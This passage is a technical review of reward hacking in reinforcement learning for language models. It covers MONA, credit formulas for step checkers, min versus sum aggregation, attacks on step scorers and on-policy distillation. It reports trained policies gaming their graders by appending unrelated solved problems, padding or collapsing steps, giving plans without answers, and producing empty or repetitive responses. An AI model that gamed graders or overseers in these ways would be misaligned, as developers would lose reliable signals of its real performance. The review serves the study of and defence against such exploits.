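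Lindner, one of the researchers, replies that the grader probably also favored more comprehensive tests, although it wasn't instructed to. He thinks this is the main reason MONA avoided trivial tests, and says the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He also points out that both methods used the same grader, so its preference cannot explain the difference between them. Both points can be true, because the program's reward outweighed the grader's preference for fuller tests under ordinary reinforcement learning, while that preference determined the outcome under MONA.

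Filan raises a harder case, in which the overseer correctly predicts a plan's good result but misses the bad way it is achieved. For example, a model might propose a new company structure that would clearly make money, but only through something the overseer would reject if they understood it. An overseer who foresees only the profit may approve the plan, while one who did not foresee the profit would have no reason to, and one who understood the whole scheme would refuse.

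Lindner accepts that this could happen, particularly if the approval comes from a prediction market, where some traders may see that a plan will score well without caring why. He doubts that a person would often predict the result accurately while misjudging the method. Farquhar and colleagues also offer no guarantee, since the first step of an exploit may look like the best available action for some other reason.

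Another objection in the discussion of the blog post is that if MONA only teaches a model to do what the overseer would have done, the training adds nothing, because the overseer could choose the actions itself. The team replies that the models' true scores rose during training. In the programming task, however, the model was told to program badly and its overseer was not, so part of the gain may come from undoing that handicap.

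### Replication and cost

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repeated and extended the grid-world part of the work. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and collect the reward twice. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the trained agent exploited the reward in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never exploited the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the original team's released data, so they confirm the published contrast without a new training run.

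Heath's own runs used an overseer that had learned from examples instead of a perfect one. The best of them showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera first. Heath did not repeat the programming experiment.

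Training an agent to have less foresight can also make it perform worse. When Farquhar and colleagues let the grid-world agent consider rewards further into the future, it tended to become both better at the task and more likely to exploit the reward. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead before hacking appeared. To use this result to decide how far ahead an agent can safely look, a designer would need to know in advance how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

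The usual example of what MONA might give up is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thinks a move is a mistake will not approve it. Filan replies that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner argues more generally that people can often judge a good idea they would not have come up with themselves.

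A theorem in the paper partly supports this. If the approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn from the next position onwards, a policy that maximizes the MONA score does at least as well as the expert. The policy can choose a better move than the expert would, but it evaluates each move as if the expert would continue from there. Filan suggests training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

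Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. They designed all three of their main environments to contain an exploit, so a method that blocked it had an advantage on the true score. They also tried more realistic tasks, but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The experiments therefore do not show how much MONA would reduce performance on tasks where the reward is mostly sound.

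## One step checker and four ways of assigning its credit

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to rank finished solutions, so no policy could learn to exploit its weaknesses. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a model that checks steps, and compared four formulas for turning that model's judgements into credit, with the same policy, problems and checker throughout. Each formula led to a different exploit, but only some runs had a format check, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the formula.

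### The policy and the checker

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. Rahman and colleagues first trained it to imitate 113,000 worked solutions with tags around every step and the final answer, so that a checker could tell the steps apart. They then trained it on 17,000 problems using GRPO with a weak KL penalty, sampling 16 responses to each problem.

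Nobody labelled steps by hand, and the checker's training data used no reference answers. A model with 32 billion parameters judged each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times. The researchers took a majority vote on every step and kept one judgement that agreed with the vote throughout. From this kind of data they trained three graders, all starting from the same model with 14 billion parameters:

- The verdict-only grader says whether the solution is correct.
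- The step grader marks each step correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict.
- The explaining grader writes a reason before each mark, then gives a verdict.

A grader's score on finished solutions was a poor guide to its value as a training signal. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the step grader scored 67.5 out of 100 and the explaining grader 65.7. But when the final verdict was the reward, the policy trained with the explaining grader averaged 41.1% on three competition-style tests (MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME), compared with 34.0% with the step grader and 33.5% with the verdict-only grader.

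### Four formulas

The comparison of formulas used the explaining grader. Let $y$ be 1 if the grader's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no, let $n$ be the number of steps in the solution, and let $k$ be the number of steps the grader marks correct.

1. **Final verdict only.** The reward is $y$. GRPO turns it into one advantage for the whole response.
2. **Verdict plus step average.** The reward is $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$, and again every token gets the same advantage.
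3. **Selective advantage.** Training starts from the advantage in the first formula. If it is positive, tokens in steps marked incorrect get zero instead. If it is negative, tokens in steps marked correct get zero.
4. **Global step reward.** Each step earns $+1/n$ if the checker accepts it and $-1/n$ if not. Training normalizes these rewards across all the steps of all 16 responses, then gives each token the sum for its own step and every later one. This sum has a weight of 20%, and the advantage from the first formula has 80%.

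The second formula uses the step marks but still assigns sequence-level credit. The marks change the size of the score, but every step in a response receives the same score. Only the last two formulas assign different credit to different steps within a response.

| Formula | Average accuracy | Exploit | How it showed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1% | appends a solved problem | reward 1.0, test accuracy near zero | format check |
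| Verdict plus step average | lowest of the four | splits work into more steps | reward and step count keep rising | none reported |
| Selective advantage | 44.0% | splits work into more steps | step count grows without limit | "step penalties" |
| Global step reward | 41.2% | puts everything in one step | step count falls to one | "step penalties" |

Rahman and colleagues say the last two exploits appeared in runs without step penalties, but never define these penalties or give their size. The accuracies of 44.0% and 41.2% presumably come from runs with step penalties.

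### A solved problem after the answer

Without a format check, the policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer, and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The right answer is 204. The policy worked out the walker's usual speed, 2.5, and gave that as its answer. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by $-\tfrac12$ and did so again. The grader gave the response full marks.

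All three graders failed in this way. With the two step-marking graders, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. With the verdict-only grader, training went smoothly until about update 400 and then collapsed. The level of credit cannot explain this difference, because each response got a single verdict in all three runs. The step-marking graders may have failed sooner because they write their verdict last, just after marking the steps of the appended problem as correct.

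*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes such a failure with two quantities. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a right answer, true accuracy is $p(1-q)$, but training maximizes only $p$. In the appending runs, $p$ was close to 1 and accuracy was close to 0, so nearly everything the grader accepted was wrong.

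The exploit is broad because the added problem can be unrelated to the question. It is easy to see, both in a single response and in the gap between reward and test accuracy. The fix was a format check that gives zero reward unless the response has one answer tag, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, found the same exploit with a different score. They rewarded each response for the model's confidence in its own output, averaged over all tokens. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the score, around update 100 the policy began appending solved problems to its responses. An easy problem adds high-confidence text, which probably raised the average. The researchers saw no such hacking when the score came from the model as it trained.

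### More steps for the same work

The second formula can pay for extra steps even when a solution fails. Suppose the verdict is no and the checker finds one bad step:

$$n = 5:\quad 0.4 \times \tfrac{4}{5} + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.32 \qquad\qquad n = 20:\quad 0.4 \times \tfrac{19}{20} + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.38$$

The longer solution is no better, but its one mistake makes up a smaller share of the steps.

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so even a lead of 0.06 can produce a large advantage. If all 16 responses to a hard problem fail, and 15 have five steps while one has 20, the long response gets an advantage of +3.87. Under the first formula, all 16 would get zero. The effect is weaker when some responses succeed. With eight fully correct responses, four failures of five steps and four of 20 steps, the short failures get −1.09 and the long ones −0.91. The incentive to split steps is therefore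 strongest on problems the policy can't solve.

If the checker accepts every step of a correct solution, adding more steps gains nothing because $k/n$ is already 1. Yet the policy's correct solutions also got longer. One problem asks for the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy reached the right answer, 70, in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270 updates. The longer solution uses separate steps for remarks such as that the notation represents a number in base $b$. The policy may have learned to add such steps on problems where they raised the reward.

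The longer solution also contains a mistake. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then drops the resulting case two steps later. If the checker caught this, the reward would still be 0.99, whereas one bad step in a correct five-step solution would lower the reward to 0.92. Extra steps therefore reduce the penalty for real mistakes as well as adding easy marks.

A person reading the 39-step solution would find it wordy but correct. Rahman and colleagues noticed the exploit in the statistics. Only under this formula did the training reward keep climbing. The average number of steps climbed with it, and test accuracy was the worst of the four. The format check was in place, but it does not limit the number of steps.

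Selective advantage creates a similar incentive in a different way. If a failed solution has equally long steps and one is marked incorrect, selective advantage penalizes only that step. The penalty therefore covers a fifth of the text when there are five steps and a twentieth when there are 20. In a successful solution with one bad step, going from five steps to 20 raises the share of the text that keeps its positive credit from 80% to 95%.

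Rahman and colleagues say the growth occurs because the checker finds few errors in long solutions, so most steps keep their advantages and the selection has little effect. This explanation is right for successful solutions, but in failed ones, steps marked correct lose their negative advantage. A long failed solution in which the checker finds no errors therefore receives no penalty, even if the final verdict is negative.

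In these runs too, the training reward rose with the step count. The reward here is only the checker's verdict, so the checker was accepting more solutions, either because they had improved or because their length led it to accept wrong ones. The second problem would also be a weakness under the first formula, though Rahman and colleagues report no growth in steps there.

### One step for the whole solution

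The fourth formula comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which divides each step's reward by the number of steps so that the reward doesn't favor longer or shorter solutions. This works before normalization. If the checker accepts every step, each of the $n$ steps earns $1/n$, and the total is 1 for any $n$.

In Rahman and colleagues' runs, however, the policy ended up putting its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags. They explain that one step then earns 1/1 instead of a diluted $1/n$. But the totals are equal, so dilution alone can't account for the collapse. The normalization can. It subtracts the group's average step reward, $\mu$, from every step, so a fully accepted solution ends up with

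$$\frac{1 - n\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the step rewards. When $\mu$ is positive, each extra step costs $\mu$.

Two entirely correct solutions show the size of the effect. One has a single step with a reward of 1, and the other has nine steps with a reward of 1/9 each. The average over the ten steps is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.267. Every token of the one-step solution gets +3.0. In the nine-step solution, each step has a normalized reward of −0.33. Since a token's credit is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps, tokens in the first step get −3.0 and those in the last get −0.33. After the 20% weighting, the one-step solution gets +0.6 and the first step of the nine-step solution gets −0.6.

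If the checker rejects most steps, $\mu$ is negative and the formula rewards extra steps instead. Whether it rewards more or fewer steps therefore depends on how many the checker accepts, which may be why the collapse came only after an initial period of training.

When a solution has only one step, the checker gives a single mark to the whole response, so step-level credit becomes sequence-level credit again. The policy could put everything in one step because it writes the step tags itself. The mathematics need not change, so someone reading the solutions could easily miss the exploit, but a chart of the average step count would show it.

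*RL Tango* used the formula under different conditions. It based the outcome reward on the true answer and kept training the checker alongside the policy. On five competition tests, it reports an average relative gain of 25.5% over training on outcomes alone. It also argues that a checker that writes out its judgements is harder to exploit, because sampling them makes the reward vary at random. But the graders in the appending runs also wrote out their judgements, and the policy beat two of them within 100 updates. Written judgements alone are not enough to prevent exploitation, though continued training of the checker might help.

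### Accuracy and the format check

Selective advantage has the best accuracy in the comparison, 2.9 points ahead of the verdict alone. This is weak evidence for ranking the formulas, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the three-test average by 1.1 points, and Rahman and colleagues give no range across repeated runs. The scores also depend on how they were measured. In the detailed results, where the policy always picks its most probable token, the verdict-only policy scores 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same three tests. Its average is then 45.1% instead of the 41.1% in the comparison, a larger difference than selective advantage's lead.

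Verdict alone and global step reward differ by only 0.06 points. Switching between the step grader and the explaining grader while keeping the first formula made a difference of about seven points, more than any reported change of formula. Training on true answers gave 38%.

The format check also makes it harder to attribute each exploit to a credit formula. The policy appended solved problems without the check, but the 39-step solution came from a run with it. Rahman and colleagues report no exploit with the check in place when the reward is the verdict alone. Without the check, a policy trained on step averages might also have appended solved problems, since 60% of its reward is the same verdict. Because the check ruled out the blatant exploit in the runs that produced subtle ones, these results don't show that coarse credit leads to blatant exploits and fine credit to subtle ones.

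Among the formulas that include the check, how a formula counts steps seems to determine the direction of the exploit. But the formulas also change the objective. Averaging and global step reward both make the score depend on the number of steps. Selective advantage keeps the verdict as its reward but uses the checker's marks to remove part of the update, so its average update no longer follows the gradient of the expected verdict. Step inflation also did not require fine-grained credit, since the step average is applied to the whole response as one number.

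### Do coarse rewards resist reward hacking?

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO with a rule-based answer checker resists reward hacking because it depends so little on other models. It says that methods with finer credit need a learned model to assign it, and that the policy can exploit that model's errors. This argument links the level of credit to the kind of grader, but the two can vary separately.

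The appending runs show that a policy can exploit a learned grader without fine-grained credit. The graders in these runs were learned models, and credit was assigned as one verdict per response, but the policy still hacked the reward completely.

Models can also hack the reward when credit is coarse and there is no learned grader. In another run, Rahman and colleagues treated the most common answer among 16 responses as the right one. The policy at first kept pace with one trained on true answers, but it collapsed after 150 updates, when it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models took shortcuts on tasks that require working out a general rule. Their rule-based checker tested only whether an answer gave the right results on the given task, and training against it taught models to skip the search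 for a rule. The shortcuts disappeared when the checker also required the answer to hold for logically equivalent versions of the task.

Some evidence favours simple outcome rewards. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a study in which errors in up to 20% of a checker's verdicts left the validation reward within one point of clean training. It also cites a comparison suggesting that the wrong programs a model writes after training were already among those it wrote before. But scattered errors differ from a flaw that the policy can trigger consistently. *Wrong the Same Way* also warns that the studies' set-ups differ too much to identify what determines the outcome.

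Only the part of Xie and colleagues' claim about graders holds up. Comparing an answer with the correct one leaves less to exploit than having a model judge it, and Rahman and colleagues report no exploit in their run with true answers. That advantage doesn't require coarse credit, since Kazemnejad and colleagues got step-level credit from an answer checker alone.

Xie and colleagues kept the rule-based check in their version with a learned outcome grader, so their experiments do not test coarse credit with a learned grader alone. Their proposed method adds finer credit by having a large language model read each response alongside a reference solution and list the wrong steps. Each token's reward is 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus a penalty if the token is in a wrong step.

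With a penalty of 5, the policy wrote longer and longer responses full of simple, correct steps. The average reward per token rose while accuracy fell. With a penalty of 1, training worked better. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 23.9% accuracy instead of 16.6% on a set of AMC competition problems, and 19.1% instead of 15.1% on an olympiad set.

The size of the penalty matters because the method compares each token with the average token in its group. Suppose a quarter of the responses are right and free of wrong steps, all responses are equally long, and wrong steps make up a fifth of the text in the others. The average token reward is then

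$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 1 = 0.35 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.25 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 5 = -0.25 .$$

A token in a correct but useless step of a failed solution earns 0. With the small penalty, 0 is below average, so training discourages such steps, but with the large one it is above average, so training encourages them.

Other projects have addressed the same problem in different ways. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose reward came partly from a judge that scored its individual turns. After update 30, the judge's reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, as the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Lowering the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques learned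 to repeat the same critique many times, so the researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

To guard against reward hacking, *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average step reward instead of the total when it trains its reward model. A policy could increase a total of positive scores simply by adding steps. Averaging prevents this, but easy steps can still dilute a bad one, as the rise from 0.32 to 0.38 shows.

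## Adding up step scores or taking the worst one

Rahman and colleagues compared four credit formulas, but their runs did not all have the same format check. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the cancellation hypothesis) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the rule that turns step scores into credit and keeping the policy, the problems and the process reward model fixed. With the usual rule, which adds up the scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates. With a rule based on the worst score, training lasted more than ten times as long before the policy exploited the scorer.

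### Two returns from the same scores

Suppose a solution has $n$ steps with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, where a negative score means that the scorer considers the step wrong. Without discounting, the ordinary return for step $t$ is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n .$$

People who use step scores to rank finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest score instead. Cheng and colleagues brought this idea into training. If $w$ is the worst step, their rule is

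$$G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led up to it, and later steps get zero because they did not affect the minimum.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores and then add them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{e^{-r_1/T} + \dots + e^{-r_n/T}}\; r_i .$$

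The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1, so in the limit $r_w^{*} = r_w$ and every other rescaled score is zero. The rescaled scores from step $t$ onwards then add up to $r_w$ if the worst step is among them and to zero if it came earlier, which is the minimum rule.

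The two rules rank complete attempts differently, as these invented scores show:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with one wrong step | 0.9, −0.5, 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| The same, after three restatements of the problem | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.5, 0.8 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Opening step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding three harmless restatements more than triples the sum and leaves the minimum unchanged. But the minimum ranks an opening step with no solution above an honest attempt with one mistake. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the scorer wrongly gives 5% of good steps a low score, a correct ten-step solution has only a 60% chance of avoiding one, compared with 95% for a one-step response.

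### Thinking steps and solving steps

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the rules with a response from training. The problem is to rotate one complex number around another by 45 degrees. The response has three steps about the approach and six that work out the answer, with several mistakes. The table gives the credit for each step before any baseline is subtracted. The last column applies their formula at $T = 0.1$, the temperature they used in training, while their own illustration uses $T = 1$.

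| Step | Kind | Score | Sum | Minimum, $T=1$ | Minimum, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
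| 8 | solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Adding up the step scores makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that received good scores. A policy trained with these updates learns to think about problems without solving them.

The minimum rule makes every step less likely. At $T = 1$, the effect is largest at step 5, the first wrong step, as Cheng and colleagues say. At the training temperature, however, the thinking steps get the same −0.66 as step 5. In a failed solution, the rule as they used it therefore gives nearly the same score to everything up to the worst step. Although it starts from step-level scores, the credit it assigns is not much finer than sequence-level credit.

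### Results on three base models

The policies trained on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight responses to each. The scorer had learned from the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Cheng and colleagues compared an answer checker alone, step scores alone under the minimum rule, and step scores plus an answer checker that covered a random 10% of the problems. These are average accuracies on five mathematics tests, in percent, for the best checkpoint of each run:

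| Base model | Before training | Answer checker | Step scores | Step scores and 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as the answer checker. On one test, runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

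The combined method's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC23, a 40-problem test on which it solved 33 problems and the other two methods solved 24 each. On the remaining four tests, all three methods average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The gains from adding answers on the other two base models are smaller but depend less on a single test.

With summation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about update 25, whether or not training included the 10% of answers. By update 80, its average had fallen to around 30%, well below that of the untrained model. According to the project's training records, *Logs of PURE*, the step-score reward was up at update 300, but almost no answers were right.

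In the same logs, however, when all 8,000 problems had answers, training with summed scores was stable and reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum rule. The choice of rule mattered when the scorer supplied most of the reward, but made little difference when an answer checker also graded every response.

### The minimum or just a limit on the total

The two rules also differ in the size of the reward they produce. Adding up ten step scores of 0.9 gives 9, while a right answer adds only 1. Taking the minimum of the same ten scores gives 0.9. The collapse under summation could therefore happen because the step scores outweigh the other rewards, in which case any rule that limits their total might prevent it.

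Earlier experiments support this. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added summed step scores to a reward for right answers. The scores were probabilities, which are never negative, so even a bad step added to the total. The policy learned to write many short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one response, the step "Step nothing." scored only 0.13, but the whole response earned 146.42, compared with 5 for a right answer.

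Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so extra steps can lose reward but never gain it. Their Delta method subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so that the terms cancel much as in potential-based shaping, except that the first step's score remains. Accuracy on competition problems with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was:

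| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| With clipping | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With both | 31.4% |

The repairs prevented the collapse without using a minimum, though they barely improved on right answers alone.

Averaging the step scores also limits the total. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the MATH test using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 71.0%, the minimum rule gave 71.4%, and GRPO without step scores gave 69.8%. Ding and colleagues object that the minimum throws away information about the good steps. Their method, which keeps every step score and shifts it up or down according to the outcome, reached 72.0%. These differences are too small to give much reason to prefer the minimum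 to any other bounded rule.

### Three exploits and their repairs

Cheng and colleagues list three exploits. In one, called "thinking without solving", the policy describes a method but never carries it out. One problem was to find the sum of three trigonometric fractions, which is 12. The policy wrote seven titled steps recommending various identities. The last step was to add the results, but the response never gave a number. This happens because the scorer rates thinking steps above solving steps and summing the scores widens the gap. The fix is to take the minimum step score instead of the sum.

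The exploit is broad because a model can write a plan for any problem, but anyone looking for an answer would notice that it was missing. The video-editing agent that gathered evidence without producing a result behaved similarly. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reports that phasing out the step rewards brought the agent's average score on three task types to 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone.

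The second exploit is to write the whole solution as one step. The policy did this by leaving out blank lines, which the software treats as the ends of steps. The cause was the baseline in an early version, which subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from each step. A response with more steps therefore had more subtracted, as under Rahman and colleagues' global step reward. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline computed per token and divided by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response. This exploit could arise with either rule for combining scores.

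In the third exploit, the policy skipped the task and wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returned an empty response. The scorer marks each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a high score to a harmless sentence that turns out to be the whole response. Training on step scores alone usually ended this way. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it happened at update 270, when the step-score reward rose and the share of right answers fell sharply.

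Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with this scorer design. To address it, they provide answers for some problems, since an empty response never matches an answer. They also suggest scorers that write out their judgements, but Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited graders of that kind too.

### Repetition that the answer checker accepted

Adding answers did not prevent every collapse. In another run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on step scores and reference answers for 10% of the problems, with double weight on the step scores. For 360 updates, training was stable, and the wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than the right ones. At update 361, the answer checker began accepting some highly repetitive responses that ran to the length limit. By update 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed.

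The answer checker grades only the answer, so the credit for a correct one also reinforces the repeated words around it. If every token has the same weight, an accepted response of 8,000 tokens contributes 20 times as many positive terms as one of 400 tokens. The step scorer didn't penalize the repetition either, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a lack of such text in its training data.

They tried giving zero reward to accepted responses that repeated much of their text word for word. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. This repetition was harder to detect by measuring exact matches, though a reader would still notice it at once.

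The explanation fits the order of events, but it rests mainly on the timing within one run. Repetition could also be an early symptom of a policy that was already failing for another reason. Charting repetition among accepted responses would have given only four updates of warning before the collapse.

### What step scorers respond to

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available step scorers from the Skywork and Qwen families, first by editing solutions without training anything. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes to the meaning had uneven effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on average with the Qwen scorer but only 0.15 with the 7B Skywork scorer, and even the Qwen scorer missed many of the false assumptions.

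Tiwari and colleagues then used an optimizer to search for short strings that raise the score of a faulty solution. With 100 added tokens, the smallest Skywork scorer's average on eight solutions not used in the search rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen scorer's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. They combine the Qwen scorer's step scores by taking the minimum. They suggest that this is why the search failed on Qwen, since a string that raises one step's score can lower another's. The scorers also differ in size and training, so the test does not isolate the effect of the minimum.

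A policy trained with reinforcement learning still learned to exploit the Qwen scorer. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, using GRPO without an answer checker. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which gets a high minimum score because it contains no mistake.

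When Tiwari and colleagues used the smallest Skywork scorer, taking the last step's score as the score for the whole solution, the policy instead wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the scorer was rewarding, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved. Accuracy had little room to rise in any case, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size.

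### Where the exploits go

The minimum rule removes the reward for padding, but the policy can still earn a high score with whatever the scorer wrongly accepts. The rule also favours short responses, because they contain fewer steps that could score badly. Independent runs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) show how much the outcome then depends on the scorer. The runs used Cheng and colleagues' code and the minimum rule with two scorers of the same design. One scorer learned from the human step labels, while the other learned, without human labels or known answers, to predict where a language model would place the first error when it judged many solutions together.

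With the human-label scorer, all three base models ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which scored about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, much sooner than in the original experiment. Adding answers for 10% of the problems did not prevent the exploit, and in one run it appeared earlier with the answers than without. So the fix that worked for Cheng and colleagues is not reliable, at least with another scorer.

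With the unsupervised scorer, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training on step scores alone with no sign of reward hacking, which counts against the claim that the left-to-right design makes the exploit inevitable. Qwen2.5-7B did hack the reward at around update 100, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. Asked for the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$, it stated the two possible equations and solved neither, for a score of 0.99. An unfinished response like this is harder to spot by reading than an empty one, but both exploits sharply reduce average response length.

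Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third scorer by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised scorer. The empty responses did not return, but Qwen2.5-7B put complete solutions into a single long step. The example printed in the paper has the right answer. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that the exploit depends mainly on the pattern of labels the scorer learned from. The faulty baseline probably did not cause these one-step responses, because the runs followed Cheng and colleagues' recommended settings.

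The zero-step exploit does not require the minimum rule either. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, crediting each part of a response with its own score relative to an average, the responses also shrank to short, meaningless strings. They suggest that low scores early in a response make the policy less likely to continue. Nobody has reported training with the unsupervised scorer and summed step scores, so it is unclear how much the minimum rule and the scorer each contributed to the two Math models' stability.

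## Distillation with a score for every token

On-policy distillation scores every token separately, which makes it the finest-grained form of credit assignment in common use. Training compares the probabilities that the student and a stronger teacher give to each token of the student's response. The method needs no step labels, answer checker or separate reward model. In several experiments from 2026, students learned to repeat themselves endlessly or to stop after one sentence, while the training signal showed improvement. The reward had looked hard to exploit because it measures agreement with a capable model.

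### The token advantage

Let $s_t$ be the prompt and everything the student has written so far. The advantage of the next token, $y_t$, is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. Averaged over all the tokens the student might write at that point, the advantage is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. This average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

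Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) calls this reward "unhackable", because the divergence is low only when the teacher rates the student's behaviour as likely. This divergence is the reverse KL, which averages over the student's probabilities. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) likewise argues that reverse KL leaves fewer opportunities for reward hacking than forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities.

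The argument holds for a student that matches its teacher perfectly. If the divergence is zero at the first token and at every later point the student reaches, the student writes the same responses as the teacher, equally often. A small student usually can't match its teacher that closely, and among imperfect students, a worse one can have the lower divergence, both in total and per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one student writes honest solutions of 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.1 per token, or 50 in total. Another always writes the same loop, which the teacher would write once in a million attempts. Its total divergence is $-\ln(10^{-6}) = 13.8$, and if the loop runs for 20,000 tokens, the average is 0.0007 per token.

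The teacher also scores each token in the context of the student's own text. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

Thinking Machines also set the discount factor to zero, after finding that higher values did not help in practice. Credit therefore spans a single token, even less than in MONA, so a token that sets up an exploit should get no credit for the reward the exploit later brings.

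### Repetition that wins the teacher's agreement

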